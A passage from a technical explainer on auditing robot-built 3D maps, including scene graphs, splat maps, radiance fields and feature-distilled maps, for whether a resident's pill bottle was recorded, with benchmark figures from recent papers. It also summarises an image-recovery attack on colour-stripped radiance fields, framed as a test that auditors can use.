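Two solid objects of this size can't have centres 2 cm apart, so obj_0163 is probably a second record of the same bottle.

The auditor next reads the edges from obj_0147, one to the nightstand ("on") and one to the bedroom ("inside"). The auditor can check "on" against the stored geometry, where the bottom of the bottle's box is at a height of 0.575 m and the nightstand's top is at about 0.57 m. A relation like "used by" can't be checked this way.

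The provenance record should then link each node to its images and models, but published systems keep only part of this record. *INHerit-SG* (Fang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) stores with each object a pointer only to the image in which the object is closest to the centre. Other images of the bottle may have shaped its node, but the node has no link to them.

The last step is to compare a sample of the map with the real room. The auditor picks nodes at random and looks for the matching objects. Then someone who hasn't seen the map lists objects in the room, and the auditor looks for their nodes. Only the second comparison can reveal objects missing from the map. If 31 of 40 sampled nodes are correct, that is 78 percent, but with so small a sample the true figure for the whole map could be anywhere from about 62 to 88 percent. Sampling small objects separately makes sense because the errors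 are concentrated there.

The only labels an auditor can filter by in a labelled map are category and object number, and it is again safer to start with position. A small box around the bottle might contain 19 points labelled "pill bottle" and 4 labelled "vase". The four "vase" points are probably part of the bottle, but a filter on "pill bottle" would have left them out.

### How a small object gets lost

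A pill bottle can drop out of an open-vocabulary graph at the very first step, when the software looks for objects in each image.

*OVIP-SG* (Hao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language model that lists the types of object visible in each image. A detector then draws a box for each word on the list, a segmentation model traces the object's outline, and CLIP computes the embedding. Because the vision-language model sometimes names things that aren't there, the software keeps only words that it lists for at least three images. If the model names the pill bottle in only two images, the detector doesn't search for it. The software also blocks a few words, including "text" and "logo", so the printing on the pharmacy label is unlikely to get its own node.

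*TRACKGRAPH* (Hellesylt, Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues, 2026) does not use names at this stage. A segmentation model outlines everything it can in every 24th image, and a second model tracks the outlines through the images in between. The software creates a node once an outline covers at least 20 vertices of the 3D mesh. With the 3 cm grid used in the benchmark tests, the bottle's whole surface has roughly 18 vertices, so it might or might not get a node. On a four-legged robot, the same software used grid cells 12.5 cm wide, and the entire bottle would fit inside one.

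### Merged and split objects

Merging can make the map record the bottle as part of the nightstand. Suppose an early outline covered both objects. The nightstand's point cloud then contains the bottle, and every later detection of the bottle lies inside it. ConceptGraphs gives such a detection the full geometric score of 1. The total only has to exceed 1.1, so the match succeeds even if the two embeddings point in almost opposite directions, and the bottle never gets its own node, however often the robot sees it.

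Hao and colleagues changed the geometric score to the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. The bottle's box measures 225 cubic centimetres and the nightstand's about 119,000, so the score falls from 1 to about 0.002. They also subtracted 0.5 if the labels differed. These changes raised recall from 15.8 to 43.2 percent for classes of object that had been merged into larger neighbours.

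The opposite error is to give one bottle two nodes. In TRACKGRAPH, a node becomes inactive when the robot moves more than about 8 m away. When the robot returns, the software rebuilds the surface and merges it with the old node if at least 42 percent of the new surface lies within 10 cm of the old one and the two look sufficiently alike. If the resident has moved the bottle 20 cm along the nightstand, no part of it is close enough, and the software creates a second node.

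For an object 5 cm wide, though, 10 cm is a loose tolerance. A different orange bottle standing right beside the old one's position would pass the distance test. The software could then merge two medicines into one node that holds the embeddings of both.

### Wrong captions and doubtful relations

*Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, by Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone, presents a system called DAAAM. To write captions in real time, DAAAM selects a few images from each stretch of video so that every object appears in at least one. It prioritizes views in which the object is large and central, and sends the images in batches to a captioning model. Each description in a given stretch is therefore based on a single view.

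The captioning model sometimes describes what is typical of an object instead of what is visible. Gorlo and colleagues give the example of elevator doors described as having handles. A model that does this could describe the printed label on a pill bottle even when the label faces the wall.

When DAAAM merges two records of an object, it keeps both descriptions with their times. This history helps an investigator who needs to know what the room was like on a certain evening, but an auditor who reads only the newest description may miss an older one that mentions the medicine.

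The INHerit-SG software identifies relations either by applying rules to the positions of bounding boxes or by asking a vision-language model. Fang and colleagues tested the resulting edges on 432 search requests. Letting the search follow edges raised accuracy from 19 to 28 percent on requests that involve a relation. Accuracy fell from 28 to 24 percent on requests with a negation, such as "the bottle that is not on the nightstand", and fell slightly on requests that combine several conditions. Fang and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong edges, which do more damage when the search uses them to rule objects out or follows several in a row. An auditor should therefore not rely on edges alone to show that something is *not* in a place.

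### Measured accuracy

In 2023, human raters judged ConceptGraphs' captions and relations only for entries in the graph, so their ratings didn't measure how many objects it had missed. Newer tests start from a list of the objects present in the scene.

OpenLex3D is a benchmark of this kind. As Hellesylt and colleagues describe it, the evaluator compares the embedding at each point of the map with a large vocabulary, takes the five closest labels, and then assigns the point to one of six categories: a synonym of the true name, something depicted on the object, something visually similar, clutter, missing, or incorrect. Every object counts equally, whatever its size, and walls, floors and ceilings are excluded. The table gives the percentages for TRACKGRAPH, ConceptGraphs and two other mapping systems, HOV-SG and OVI-MAP (in its standard configuration).

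| System | Replica: synonym | Replica: incorrect | ScanNet++: synonym | ScanNet++: incorrect | HM3D: synonym | HM3D: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGraphs | 41 | 22 | 26 | 44 | 27 | 47 |
| HOV-SG | 45 | 16 | 40 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| OVI-MAP | 49 | 12 | 29 | 29 | 37 | 33 |
| TRACKGRAPH | 50 | 17 | 35 | 29 | 32 | 39 |

Even with five guesses per point, no system found a correct name more than half the time. The best results were 40 percent on ScanNet++, which is made from real-world recordings, and 37 percent on HM3D, which has larger and more varied buildings. A home is more like the scenes in these two datasets than the compact synthetic scenes in Replica.

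Hao and colleagues' test on Replica measured how accurately individual points were labelled from a fixed list of 52 classes, so it also indicates how accurate a labelled map would be. OVIP-SG reached a mean class accuracy of 51 percent, against 45 for ConceptGraphs under the same rules. They also sorted the real objects in each of six scenes into thirds by surface area and counted how many the map contained as separate objects with reasonably accurate outlines. OVIP-SG found 71 percent of the large objects, 58 percent of the medium ones and 25 percent of the small ones, while ConceptGraphs found 16 percent of the small ones. A pill bottle would almost certainly belong to the small third, so an auditor should expect the map to lack a proper node for it more often than not.

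Gorlo and colleagues tested DAAAM on questions about recordings, some over half an hour long, from a robot that drove through large indoor and outdoor areas. They first corrected an existing set of 210 questions, partly because its answers gave the robot's position when it saw an object instead of the object's own position. A language model using DAAAM's graph answered 71 percent of the descriptive questions correctly, compared with 30 percent using ConceptGraphs. With DAAAM's graph, its answers to "where" questions were off by 42 m on average. Part of that error is due to the length of the routes, which were up to 1.6 km, but we can't conclude from this result that a search would find the right nightstand.

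They then replaced the written descriptions with image crops. Accuracy on the descriptive questions rose to 78 percent, but the position error grew to 50 m and the time error grew from 1.8 to 2.4 minutes. For an audit, this suggests using the text to find candidate entries and the images to confirm them.

### The part of a node that nobody can read

A node's embedding is a long row of numbers, none of which stands for "orange" or "medicine". The auditor can only compare the whole vector with the embeddings of chosen phrases, and the result depends on which phrases are chosen. The best match can also differ from the node's readable label. In one of the scenes that Hao and colleagues tested, the detector had correctly labelled a sofa, but the object's embedding was closer to "cushion" by a margin of 0.005. When they used the detectors' labels as well as the embeddings, the mean class accuracy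 of the same maps rose from 51 to 65 percent.

TRACKGRAPH's nodes have no labels, so a full listing of the graph doesn't name any of the objects. Each node holds a box, a position and a set of embeddings, one for every unbroken stretch of video in which the software followed the object. A search for "pill bottle" ranks the nodes by their best-matching embedding, so some node comes first even if the map contains no pill bottle.

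An embedding can also contain information that the text beside it lacks. Gorlo and colleagues tried to find each of 2,573 photographed objects from a description written by a person. CLIP embeddings ranked the right object first in 19.6 percent of cases, embeddings of machine-written descriptions did so in 18.1 percent, and using both raised this to 25.1 percent. Some of the gain could come from averaging two noisy scores, but the researchers conclude that the two kinds of data hold complementary information. Rewriting the bottle's caption therefore doesn't change what its embedding contains.

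The extra information can include an object's surroundings. TRACKGRAPH computes embeddings from rectangular crops with a margin, so the bottle can affect the nightstand's embedding as well as its caption. When OVIP-SG averages embeddings, it gives more weight to views where the object appears large and central. In the earlier camera example, the view of the bottle from 0.4 m would get about 14 times the weight of the view from 1.5 m if both were equally central, so one close-up can dominate the embedding.

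### Storing sentences instead

Fang and colleagues argue that visual features alone are a poor way to store meaning, and that a robot's map should hold descriptions in ordinary language. They favor language because it is explicit, its parts can be combined, and it matches how people phrase requests. Their graph has floors, rooms, functional areas and objects, with written tags and summaries. A language model splits a request into conditions, and the software checks each against the stored text. If the search returns the wrong object, an auditor can see which condition failed.

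INHerit-SG ranked the right object first for 33 percent of 864 requests and among the first five for 62 percent. The strongest competitor, in its original configuration, ranked it first for 27 percent. In three real buildings, human reviewers judged INHerit-SG successful in 52 percent of 82 searches, and the next best system in 43 percent. These comparisons test the text together with the search method built around it, so they don't show how much the text alone contributes.

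The complete text for one scene is about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When Gemini 2.5 Pro read all of it for each request, it ranked the right object first 40 percent of the time, and each request cost about 9 cents and took about 17 seconds. When the model only parsed the request and ordinary software did the search, the cost fell to 1.4 cents, but the success rate fell to 31 percent. Qwen3.6-Flash, a cheaper hosted model, read the complete text for less than one cent per request and came close to the best result.

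Small models that can run locally gave the opposite result. Qwen2.5-VL-3B succeeded in 5 percent of cases when it read the whole text and in 27 percent when it only parsed the request. An operator who wants the best search results therefore has a reason to send the full description of a home to an outside company, which would then also receive the sentence about the medicine.

Text can also go out of date at several levels. INHerit-SG updates its overall structure only when the robot changes room or floor, which halved the update time compared with updating after every six selected images. A summary of the bedroom could therefore still mention the bottle for a while after the bottle's own entry has changed. The text gives an auditor more to read, but the nodes still contain unreadable embeddings, and the software uses visual similarity to match new observations with old nodes.

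### Not in the graph, not recognised or never seen

If every search for the bottle comes back empty, the auditor knows only that the graph has no matching entry. There are several possible reasons, and they leave different data behind:

| Situation | Evidence | What the operator may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The camera never saw the bottle | No view covered the nightstand while the bottle stood there | No camera data about it |
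| The camera saw it, but no model recognised it | Stored images show it, but no text names it | Images, and points or embeddings filed under another object |
| A model named it, but it got no node | An image has the tag "pill bottle" | Images and the tag |
| It has a node with the wrong name | A node at the right position says "glue stick" | Images and a complete node |

INHerit-SG's failures suggest that unrecognized objects are much more common than objects with no entry at all. In 230 of the 864 requests, the map had a node near the target but none of a suitable category. Only 12 requests had no node nearby. However, "nearby" is a loose test, because a bottle merged into the nightstand's node would still pass it.

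To separate these cases, the auditor can borrow from the search procedure in OVIP-SG. The software looks first for a matching node, then for a matching tag on an old image. If it finds neither, it runs a stronger detector on old images from the most likely part of the home. An object counts as a candidate only if detections from at least three images fall in the same 25 cm cube. A vision-language model then checks a crop. In a recording from a real office, this procedure found a pack of instant noodles that was missing from the map.

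As a last resort, the robot drives around and looks. Hao and colleagues tested this stage with 44 requests in two scanned buildings, half of them for objects that the official annotations listed as absent. The robot found 20 of the 22 present objects and correctly reported 14 of the 22 absent ones as absent. In the other eight cases, the images contained something like the target, so the annotations may have been incomplete. Two of the robot's 16 reports of absence were wrong.

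However, searching the room can't establish whether a request to forget has been met. The resident may have thrown the bottle away last week, and the old images would still show it, so the auditor needs to search the tags and stored images. If the operator has already discarded the images, a log of camera positions may still show whether the robot ever faced the nightstand, but not whether a model failed to recognise the bottle.

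Some graphs contain almost no objects until someone asks for one. *FOUND-IT* (Maggio, Gorlo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the robot stores images, each with a single embedding for the whole image. When a user searches for "pill bottle", the software picks the most promising images, outlines the bottle and saves it as a new object with a point cloud and a box. The list of nodes is therefore mainly a record of what people have asked for.

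An empty result is weak evidence here too, because in a test apartment the system found 66 percent of the objects when asked for them by name, even with accurate camera positions and depth. A successful search adds the bottle to the graph, so an auditor who searched the live map instead of a copy would have to delete that new node too.

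## Looking inside a radiance field or splat map

A radiance field or splat map has no list of objects to search, so the auditor renders pictures of the bedroom and looks for the pill bottle in them.

### Taking the pictures

The best places to start are the positions from which the robot took its photographs, because the fitting program compared the map with real images there. New positions then fill the gaps. *GSMem* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot can choose them. The software draws a box around the region of interest and places 108 candidate cameras in a ring around it, one every 10 degrees at each of three elevation angles. It discards any camera inside a wall or a piece of furniture. It then scores the rest on how many of 14 points on the box they can see (the eight corners and the centres of the six faces) and on whether the box fills a suitable share of the image.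 For the ten best, it also checks how solid the map looks inside the box, and it uses the camera with the highest total score.

An auditor should keep every usable viewpoint, even though a robot needs only one good picture, because the bottle may appear only in a picture that scores badly. If the nightstand is against a wall, about half of the 108 cameras would be inside or behind the wall, leaving roughly 50.

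From each viewpoint, the auditor renders colour, depth and total opacity. Depth comes from the same weighted sum as colour, with the distance $z_i$ of each sample or Gaussian in place of its colour:

$$D = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,z_i$$

This gives the wrong depth for half-transparent objects. The earlier ray through the bottle gave a weight of 0.70 to the bottle's front, 0.15 to its back and 0.15 to the wall. If these are 1.48 m, 1.53 m and 2.00 m away, the computed depth is 1.57 m, which is in the air 4 cm behind the bottle. The auditor can avoid this error by also recording the distance at which the ray has lost half its strength, here 1.48 m. Total opacity shows where the map is empty. A low value on the nightstand probably means that the robot never photographed that spot properly.

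The auditor then runs an object detector over the colour pictures, and a person looks through the close-ups. The auditor uses the depth to convert each detection into a position in the room, so six detections of one bottle become one entry. Saving the camera position and the detector's version with each picture lets someone else repeat the inspection.

Some robot systems also retouch their renderings. Lu and colleagues pass each rendering through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to improve its quality before a vision-language model processes it. On a tenth of a navigation benchmark, this raised the success rate from 69.8 to 71.1 percent. An auditor should switch off this step, because a generator can add plausible details that the map doesn't contain, possibly including something that looks like a bottle.

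### Unnamed objects and printed text

A rendering can show things that no model identified while the robot was mapping. Lu and colleagues keep a scene graph beside their splat map. In one of their examples, the detector missed a white robe, so the graph had no node for it, but the robot could still find the robe in the Gaussians. In another, the detector labelled a white door as a refrigerator. In a third, a stored snapshot was too coarse and badly angled for a model to recognise some hanging clothes, and a rendering from a better position solved the problem. But a text search over the Gaussians suggested where to look, so these cases don't show that an auditor would have found the robe by chance.

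Larger tests had similar results. Lu and colleagues' system scored 55.4 out of 100 on 184 questions about buildings that a robot had to explore, compared with 52.6 for a system that stored snapshots and 47.2 for one that used a ConceptGraphs scene graph. The systems also explored differently, so the map may not explain the whole gap.

*SplatReasoner* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed exploration from the comparison by asking 1,623 questions about existing recordings. The system picks the best recorded camera position for each relevant object, renders four more views around it, and chooses between them. It scored 57.8, compared with 54.6 for stored snapshots and 36.5 for text descriptions from ConceptGraphs. People who saw the full recordings scored about 87. Using only its final chosen views, the system scored 54.5, no better than the snapshots. It reached 57.8 only by checking the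 answer against the one from the recorded camera positions, so an auditor has good reason to look at both kinds of view.

A picture can also show text, which a graph usually leaves out. In *3DGS-SC*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) fitted splat maps to ten computer-generated scenes of monitors displaying documents, spreadsheets and other text, then ran text-recognition software on renderings from new viewpoints. Across five splatting methods, the software read 73.5 to 86.2 percent of the text items exactly right.

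The usual measures of image quality didn't predict which method's images would be most readable. Within the screen area, the methods with the best and worst reading scores were almost equally close to the true image, pixel by pixel. An operator therefore needs a reading test to support a claim that a map is too blurry to reveal a label. Zhang and colleagues had no reading scores for the original images, so some of the errors may come from the text-recognition software and not from the maps.

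A pharmacy label is also much smaller than a monitor. With the camera from the earlier example, one pixel covers 2.5 mm of the bottle from 1.5 m away, so letters 2 mm high can't be read. Moving the virtual camera closer only enlarges the blur. If the robot once photographed the bottle from 0.4 m, a pixel in that photo covers about 0.7 mm, and a name printed in 6 mm letters might be readable. The viewing angle matters too. *Hybrid Analytical-Learned Representations for Preserving Machine-Readable Patterns in Gaussian Splatting* (2025) measures the widest angle at which a QR code in a splat scene can still be decoded.

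### Working out the coverage

If no picture shows the bottle, the auditor has to say how much of the map the pictures covered. Kim and colleagues measure visibility in a way that accounts for objects blocking each other. For each pixel, their software finds the Gaussian that contributes most to the colour. An object's visibility from a given viewpoint is the share of its Gaussians that are the largest contributor to at least one pixel.

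An auditor can apply the same rule to a whole region and combine the views. Suppose the box around the top of the nightstand contains 6,000 Gaussians:

| View | Visible Gaussians | Not seen in earlier views | Total seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the door | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| From the bed | 2,100 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| From above | 1,500 | 600 | 4,200 |

Coverage is 4,200 out of 6,000, or 70 percent. Adding up the first column would wrongly give 6,000, or 100 percent. Even 93 percent coverage wouldn't rule out the bottle, because its 400 Gaussians are less than 7 percent of the region and could all be in the part that no view showed.

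Full coverage is usually impossible, because Gaussians buried beneath a surface are never the largest contributor to a pixel. The auditor can plot the unseen Gaussians by position to help judge whether they matter. Those scattered under the nightstand's surface are probably harmless, but a compact group behind the lamp is a reason to make another picture. A radiance field has no Gaussians to count, so the auditor can instead divide the region into 1 cm cubes, keep those with high density, and check which appear in a picture.

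A picture can show the bottle without showing its label. Suppose the label is legible only from within 40 degrees of straight on, which gives a window of 80 degrees. If the auditor takes pictures around the bottle 60 degrees apart, at least one will show the label. But if the lamp blocks half of the window, only 40 degrees remain, and there is a one in three chance that no picture shows the label. With pictures 10 degrees apart, about four would show it even with the lamp in the way.

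Colour that changes with viewing direction can also hide objects. In both kinds of map, the bottle can look orange from the bed but nearly white from the door, where the plastic reflected a window, and a detector may then mistake it for part of the wall. Colours can be badly wrong from directions where the robot never took a photograph, because the fitting had no images to check them against. Lu and colleagues avoid this in their robot's map by giving each Gaussian a single fixed colour, but the lamp would still block the view.

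Pictures rendered from the map can prove that it contains a bottle, but they don't provide a complete inventory. There are endless possible viewpoints, and the detector misses some of what each one shows. The robot may also have photographed the bottle only once or twice, so it could be too faint in the map for anyone to notice.

### Recovering pictures without the colours

An operator might offer to delete the colours from a radiance field and keep only the shapes, which the robot can still use to locate itself. Pietrantoni, Humenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Can we make NeRF-based visual localization privacy-preserving?*, tested whether this protects the room's privacy.

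Pietrantoni and colleagues used ZipNeRF, a radiance field that combines a grid of stored values with small networks. One network takes information about a point and produces its density and a list of numbers that describes the point internally. A second network, the colour head, turns that description into a colour. The researchers fitted ZipNeRF to photographs in the normal way and then removed the colour head.

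To attack what was left, they rendered the internal descriptions as if they were colours, using the same weighted sum along each ray. Each pixel of the resulting image is a list of numbers that a person can't interpret. They then trained a separate inversion network to turn such images into grayscale photographs. They trained it to match real photographs, using about 10,000 rendered views from scenes for which those photographs were available. They chose grayscale because it helped the network work on new scenes, where familiar objects may have different colours.

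When the inversion network was then tested on scenes from a different dataset, the pictures it recovered showed their rough shapes and shading, and sometimes textures and small objects. This wasn't guaranteed, since each radiance field is fitted separately and could encode its scene differently.

To measure the leak, Pietrantoni and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each original photograph and each recovered picture, then computed how similar the two descriptions were. In one example, the original showed a cluttered kitchen counter. The description of the recovered picture correctly mentioned a potted plant on a counter, with a bowl, a cup, a bottle, a knife and a spoon.

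They also built an alternative called ppNeSF, which trains the map to reproduce one of 100 labels for each pixel instead of the photographs themselves. The training program creates the labels by grouping similar-looking pixels, so they have no names. Many different patches of colour share a label, which discards most of the texture. LLaVA described the picture of the same kitchen counter recovered from ppNeSF as a cloudy sky.

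| Scene | ZipNeRF without colour head | ppNeSF |
|---|---|---|
| Bonsai | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Room | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Kitchen | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Chess | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Stairs | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Average, 7 scenes of mip-NeRF 360 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Average, 7 scenes of 7Scenes | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Average, 6 scenes of Indoor6 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The averages in this table are recalculated from the individual scene scores because two of the averages printed for ppNeSF don't match their rows. ppNeSF had the lower similarity in all 20 scenes. The scores aren't percentages of recovered content, since even descriptions of a kitchen and a cloudy sky can have some similarity. There is no score for pairs of unrelated pictures to serve as a baseline, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. That difference is large for Bonsai and much smaller for Chess and Stairs.

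A further test supports the idea that the photographs cause the leak. Pietrantoni and colleagues retrained ppNeSF with photographs as an additional target, then removed its colour head. They compared the recovered pictures with the originals using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, so a higher score means a worse recovery. On the mip-NeRF 360 scenes, the average was 0.76 for the normal ppNeSF, 0.66 for the version also trained on photographs, and 0.60 for ZipNeRF.

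Reducing the number of colours in the training photographs had a less clear effect. On the Chess scene, it raised ZipNeRF's LPIPS score from 0.53 to 0.59, close to ppNeSF's 0.60. ZipNeRF's score on FID, another measure of image quality, stayed much closer to its original value. The researchers conclude that the protection is still far weaker than ppNeSF's, but of these two measures, only FID supports that conclusion.

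### What an attacker needs

The attack requires the complete map, including its internal descriptions, so someone who can only request rendered images from a server can't carry it out. In these tests, the attacker also knew the exact camera positions of the original photographs. An operator or auditor would normally have these, but a thief with only the map file would have to guess them, although depth images would help to find sensible positions.

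Later work on scene coordinate regression, another kind of map, suggests that attackers can succeed with less. This method trains a network to predict where in the room each part of an image lies. Pietrantoni and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied how well such networks protect privacy. *Seeing Through the Weights* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the shape of the scene from such a network, then produces images from arbitrary viewpoints.

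Recovery from ZipNeRF was also partial. In another example, the description of the recovered picture mentioned a cat, but the description of the original did not. Neither the descriptions nor the image measures show how often the attack recovers small objects or printed text, so we don't know how well it would recover a pill bottle. Pietrantoni and colleagues also argue that every radiance field fitted to photographs has this problem, because the designs and training methods are similar. That is plausible, but they only attacked fields that share ZipNeRF's basic design.

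An auditor can use the same attack as a test. If the recovered picture clearly shows a bottle on the nightstand, the operator can't claim that deleting the colours removed the bottle from the map. If the picture shows only a blur, a better inversion network might still recover the bottle.

ppNeSF may not satisfy the resident either. Pietrantoni and colleagues don't count rough shapes, or the mere presence of a type of object, as a privacy leak. A ppNeSF map could therefore still have a bottle-shaped bump on the nightstand. The map does remain useful for navigation. In six of the seven 7Scenes locations, it placed the camera with a median error below 2 cm, though on the staircase the error was 29 cm. *Gaussian Splatting Feature Fields for Privacy-Preserving Visual Localization* (2025) applies a similar approach to splat maps. It also describes the failure of an earlier defence, which replaced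 the points of a map with lines. The lines preserved enough of the geometry for attackers to recover the points, and from those the images.

### Reading the Gaussians directly

Splat maps seem easier to inspect, because a plain splat map is a list of Gaussians. The auditor can select every Gaussian within a few centimetres of the bottle's position and read its size, colour and opacity. Suppose this gives 390 orange Gaussians, 110 white ones and 120 brown ones. The orange ones form a shape about 9 cm tall, which fits the bottle. The white ones could belong to the pharmacy label or to the base of the lamp.

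A plain Gaussian has no label, so a list of Gaussians doesn't show which ones make up an object. Kim and colleagues' software has to label the Gaussians and group nearby ones before treating them as an object. Sizes can mislead too. When they weighted each Gaussian by its volume and opacity, a few very large stray ones dominated the result, and simple counting worked slightly better. An auditor can render the selected Gaussians alone on a blank background to see whether they look like a bottle, but that again means inspecting a picture.

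Many newer splat maps aren't plain lists, either. Wang, Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Is Gaussian Splatting Becoming Neural Again?*, examined 19 splatting methods and asked where each one uses a neural network. They looked at five possible uses:

- calculating properties such as colour or opacity
- sharing information between Gaussians through a common spatial structure
- adjusting properties to the viewing direction
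- deciding where Gaussians go or how many there are
- producing the whole map from photographs without fitting it to each scene

Fourteen of the 19 methods use networks in at least one of these ways, and all 14 use them to calculate properties. Ten share information through a spatial structure. Wang and colleagues chose the methods as representative examples, so we can't use these counts to estimate what share of all splat maps contain networks.

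In Scaffold-GS, for instance, the file stores lists of numbers at anchor points, and a shared network turns them into Gaussians based on the camera's position. An auditor can ask the operator to export those Gaussians, but the export is correct for only one camera position. Six of the methods use a network to create the map, but the result can be an ordinary list of Gaussians. The auditor therefore needs to know what the saved file contains, not just how the operator made it.

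Wang and colleagues also tested the networks' effect by comparing four versions of one splatting program on the nine scenes of mip-NeRF 360, moving more of the map into shared networks each time. Higher scores are better for PSNR, which compares pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure. Lower scores are better for LPIPS.

| What the networks calculate | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
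| Nothing | 27.21 | 0.815 | 0.214 |
| Colour | 27.48 | 0.817 | 0.207 |
| Colour and opacity, with shared spatial information | 27.76 | 0.820 | 0.196 |
| The same, plus shape and small shifts in position | 27.73 | 0.814 | 0.204 |

The third version was the best on all three measures. Its PSNR gain over the plain version corresponds to roughly 12 percent less squared error. Moving the shapes into the network as well brought no further benefit. The differences are small, and there are no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. The plain version's scores are also identical to published figures that the paper quotes elsewhere, so they may not come from a new run.

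Developers have a reason to adopt shared networks because they produce better pictures, but they can make a map harder to edit. Wang and colleagues warn that changing one shared value may affect many Gaussians, though they didn't measure how far such changes spread. In their best version, each Gaussian still has its own position, size and rotation, so an auditor could select and measure everything near the bottle, but would have to run the network to find out whether those Gaussians are orange. Opacity can also depend on the viewing direction, so a bottle could be solid when seen from the bed and invisible from the door.

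## Searching a feature-distilled map with words

An auditor who inspects a dense learned map through rendered pictures has to look at all of them. With a feature-distilled map, the auditor can type "pill bottle", and the software highlights the places that best match the phrase. The map contains no names, so the search relies on the copied features, which usually come from CLIP.

### Copying features into the map

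Distillation means training one model to reproduce the output of another. Here, training the map to reproduce an image model's output takes three steps.

1. The image model computes a target feature, which is a list of numbers, for each pixel of each photograph.
2. The software gives each Gaussian $i$ a feature $\mathbf{f}_i$ of its own and renders these features with the same weights as the colours, so that pixel $p$ gets $\mathbf{F}(p) = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$.
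3. It compares the rendered features with the targets and adjusts the map's features to reduce the difference.

The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

$$L = \sum_{t}\sum_{p} d\big(\mathbf{F}_t(p),\, \mathbf{F}^{*}_t(p)\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the photographs, $\mathbf{F}^{*}$ is the target and $d$ measures how far apart two features are. Some systems add up the absolute differences between the numbers. Others use the negative of the cosine similarity. In a radiance field, a network computes $\mathbf{f}$ at each sample along the ray, and the rest is the same.

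Suppose a feature has only two numbers, (1, 0) for the bottle and (0, 1) for the wall. The earlier ray through the bottle gave weights of 0.70 and 0.15 to the bottle's front and back and 0.15 to the wall behind it, so the rendered feature is (0.85, 0.15). The target is (1, 0), and the absolute differences add up to 0.30. To reduce them, the software pushes all three features towards (1, 0) in proportion to their weights. The wall's feature therefore gets about a fifth of the push that the bottle's front receives. Photographs that show this patch of wall without the bottle push its feature back towards (0, 1). If there are none, the patch keeps some of the bottle's feature. *LERF* (Kerr, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of blurring for objects that are close to a surface and have no side views.

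CLIP gives one embedding for a whole image and none for single pixels, which complicates the first step. Kerr and colleagues cut each photograph into overlapping crops of seven sizes and computed an embedding for each crop. Their map takes a size as an extra input, so one point on the pharmacy label can match "label" at a small size and "nightstand" at a large one. *LangSplat* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a segmentation model to outline subparts, parts and whole objects, and computed an embedding for each cut-out. Each Gaussian gets three features, one per level. A cut-out of the label contains less of the nightstand than a rectangular crop does, which gives sharper boundaries.

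In both systems, training the features does not change the shapes or colours, so an operator could delete the features and keep an ordinary radiance field or splat map.

### Free text or object numbers

The kind of feature determines what an auditor can search for, and CLIP features allow searches with any phrase. According to Kerr and colleagues, CLIP-Fields, an early system, computes embeddings only for crops chosen by an object detector, so it mostly finds things the detector has detected. LERF computes them everywhere. In new views of five scenes, its best-matching pixel fell on the right object for 80 percent of the labelled examples, compared with 55 percent for a detector that searched the rendered pictures. LERF also found a mug from the word printed on it, so an auditor should search for the names of the medicine and the resident as well as "pill bottle".

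LangSplat applied the idea to splat maps. On an extended version of the same test, it located 84 percent of objects, compared with 74 percent for LERF. Feature 3DGS, published in 2024, also attaches distilled features to Gaussians.

Gaussian Grouping, from the same year, stores an identity feature in each Gaussian instead. According to *EviSplat* (Moon, Shimomura and colleagues, 2026), the features are learned from outlines of each object that a tracker links across the photographs. A user can select object 147 and get its Gaussians, but the identity features have no connection to the phrase "pill bottle". *Semantic Consistent Language Gaussian Splatting for Point-Level Open-vocabulary Querying* (Yin, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested text searches using a procedure in Gaussian Grouping's software that matches the phrase to objects in the first photograph. In one office, the overlap with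 the correct objects was zero. Yin and colleagues explain that the search returns an empty result when the object is missing from the first photograph.

One advantage of identity features is that an auditor can render each numbered object and look at it, including things nobody would have thought to search for. This fails if the outlines put the bottle and the nightstand under one number.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

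The usual test is LERF-OVS, a set of four scenes in which people have outlined objects by hand. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. If the bottle covers 720 pixels and the search highlights 500 of them and nothing else, the IoU is 69 percent.

| System | What the search examines | Mean IoU (percent) |
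|---|---|---|
| LERF | Rendered features | 37.4 |
| LangSplat | Rendered features | 51.4 |
| GaussianDS | Rendered features | 60.5 |
| LangSplat | Single Gaussians | 7.7 |
| Yin and colleagues' method | Single Gaussians | 42.5 |
| EviSplat | Single Gaussians | 70.7 |

*GaussianDS* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) trains colours, depth and features together from the start. It first sorts the photographs by camera position so that a video model can follow each object from one picture to the next. During training it penalises wrong features along depth edges, where one surface ends and a more distant one begins. In a kitchen scene, the depth and edge terms together raised the IoU from 32 to 61 percent. Zhang, Zhan and Wang acknowledge that depth helps little where only the surface pattern changes. A pharmacy label is such a case, since it lies flat on the plastic.

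The paper calls 60.5 percent a new state of the art, but Moon and colleagues list 65.6 percent for CCL-LGS and 65.0 percent for OpenGaFF in searches of rendered features. Because joint training lets the features influence where the Gaussians end up, an operator who later removes the features from a GaussianDS map doesn't get back the map that photographs alone would have produced.

EviSplat, which has the highest score in the table, keeps a separate CLIP embedding for every cut-out instead of averaging them. It groups the embeddings by object and links each one to its source photograph. For each search, it scores all of an object's cut-outs and averages the higher half of the scores. Either of the two close-ups that show the label can then still raise the object's score, whereas averaging the embeddings of all thirty views could obscure its effect. On average, the right object's score exceeded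 its nearest competitor's by 0.065 when Moon and colleagues averaged the features first, and by 0.078 when they chose the best views for each phrase. The links to photographs also give the auditor part of a provenance record, but the operator has many more embeddings to delete.

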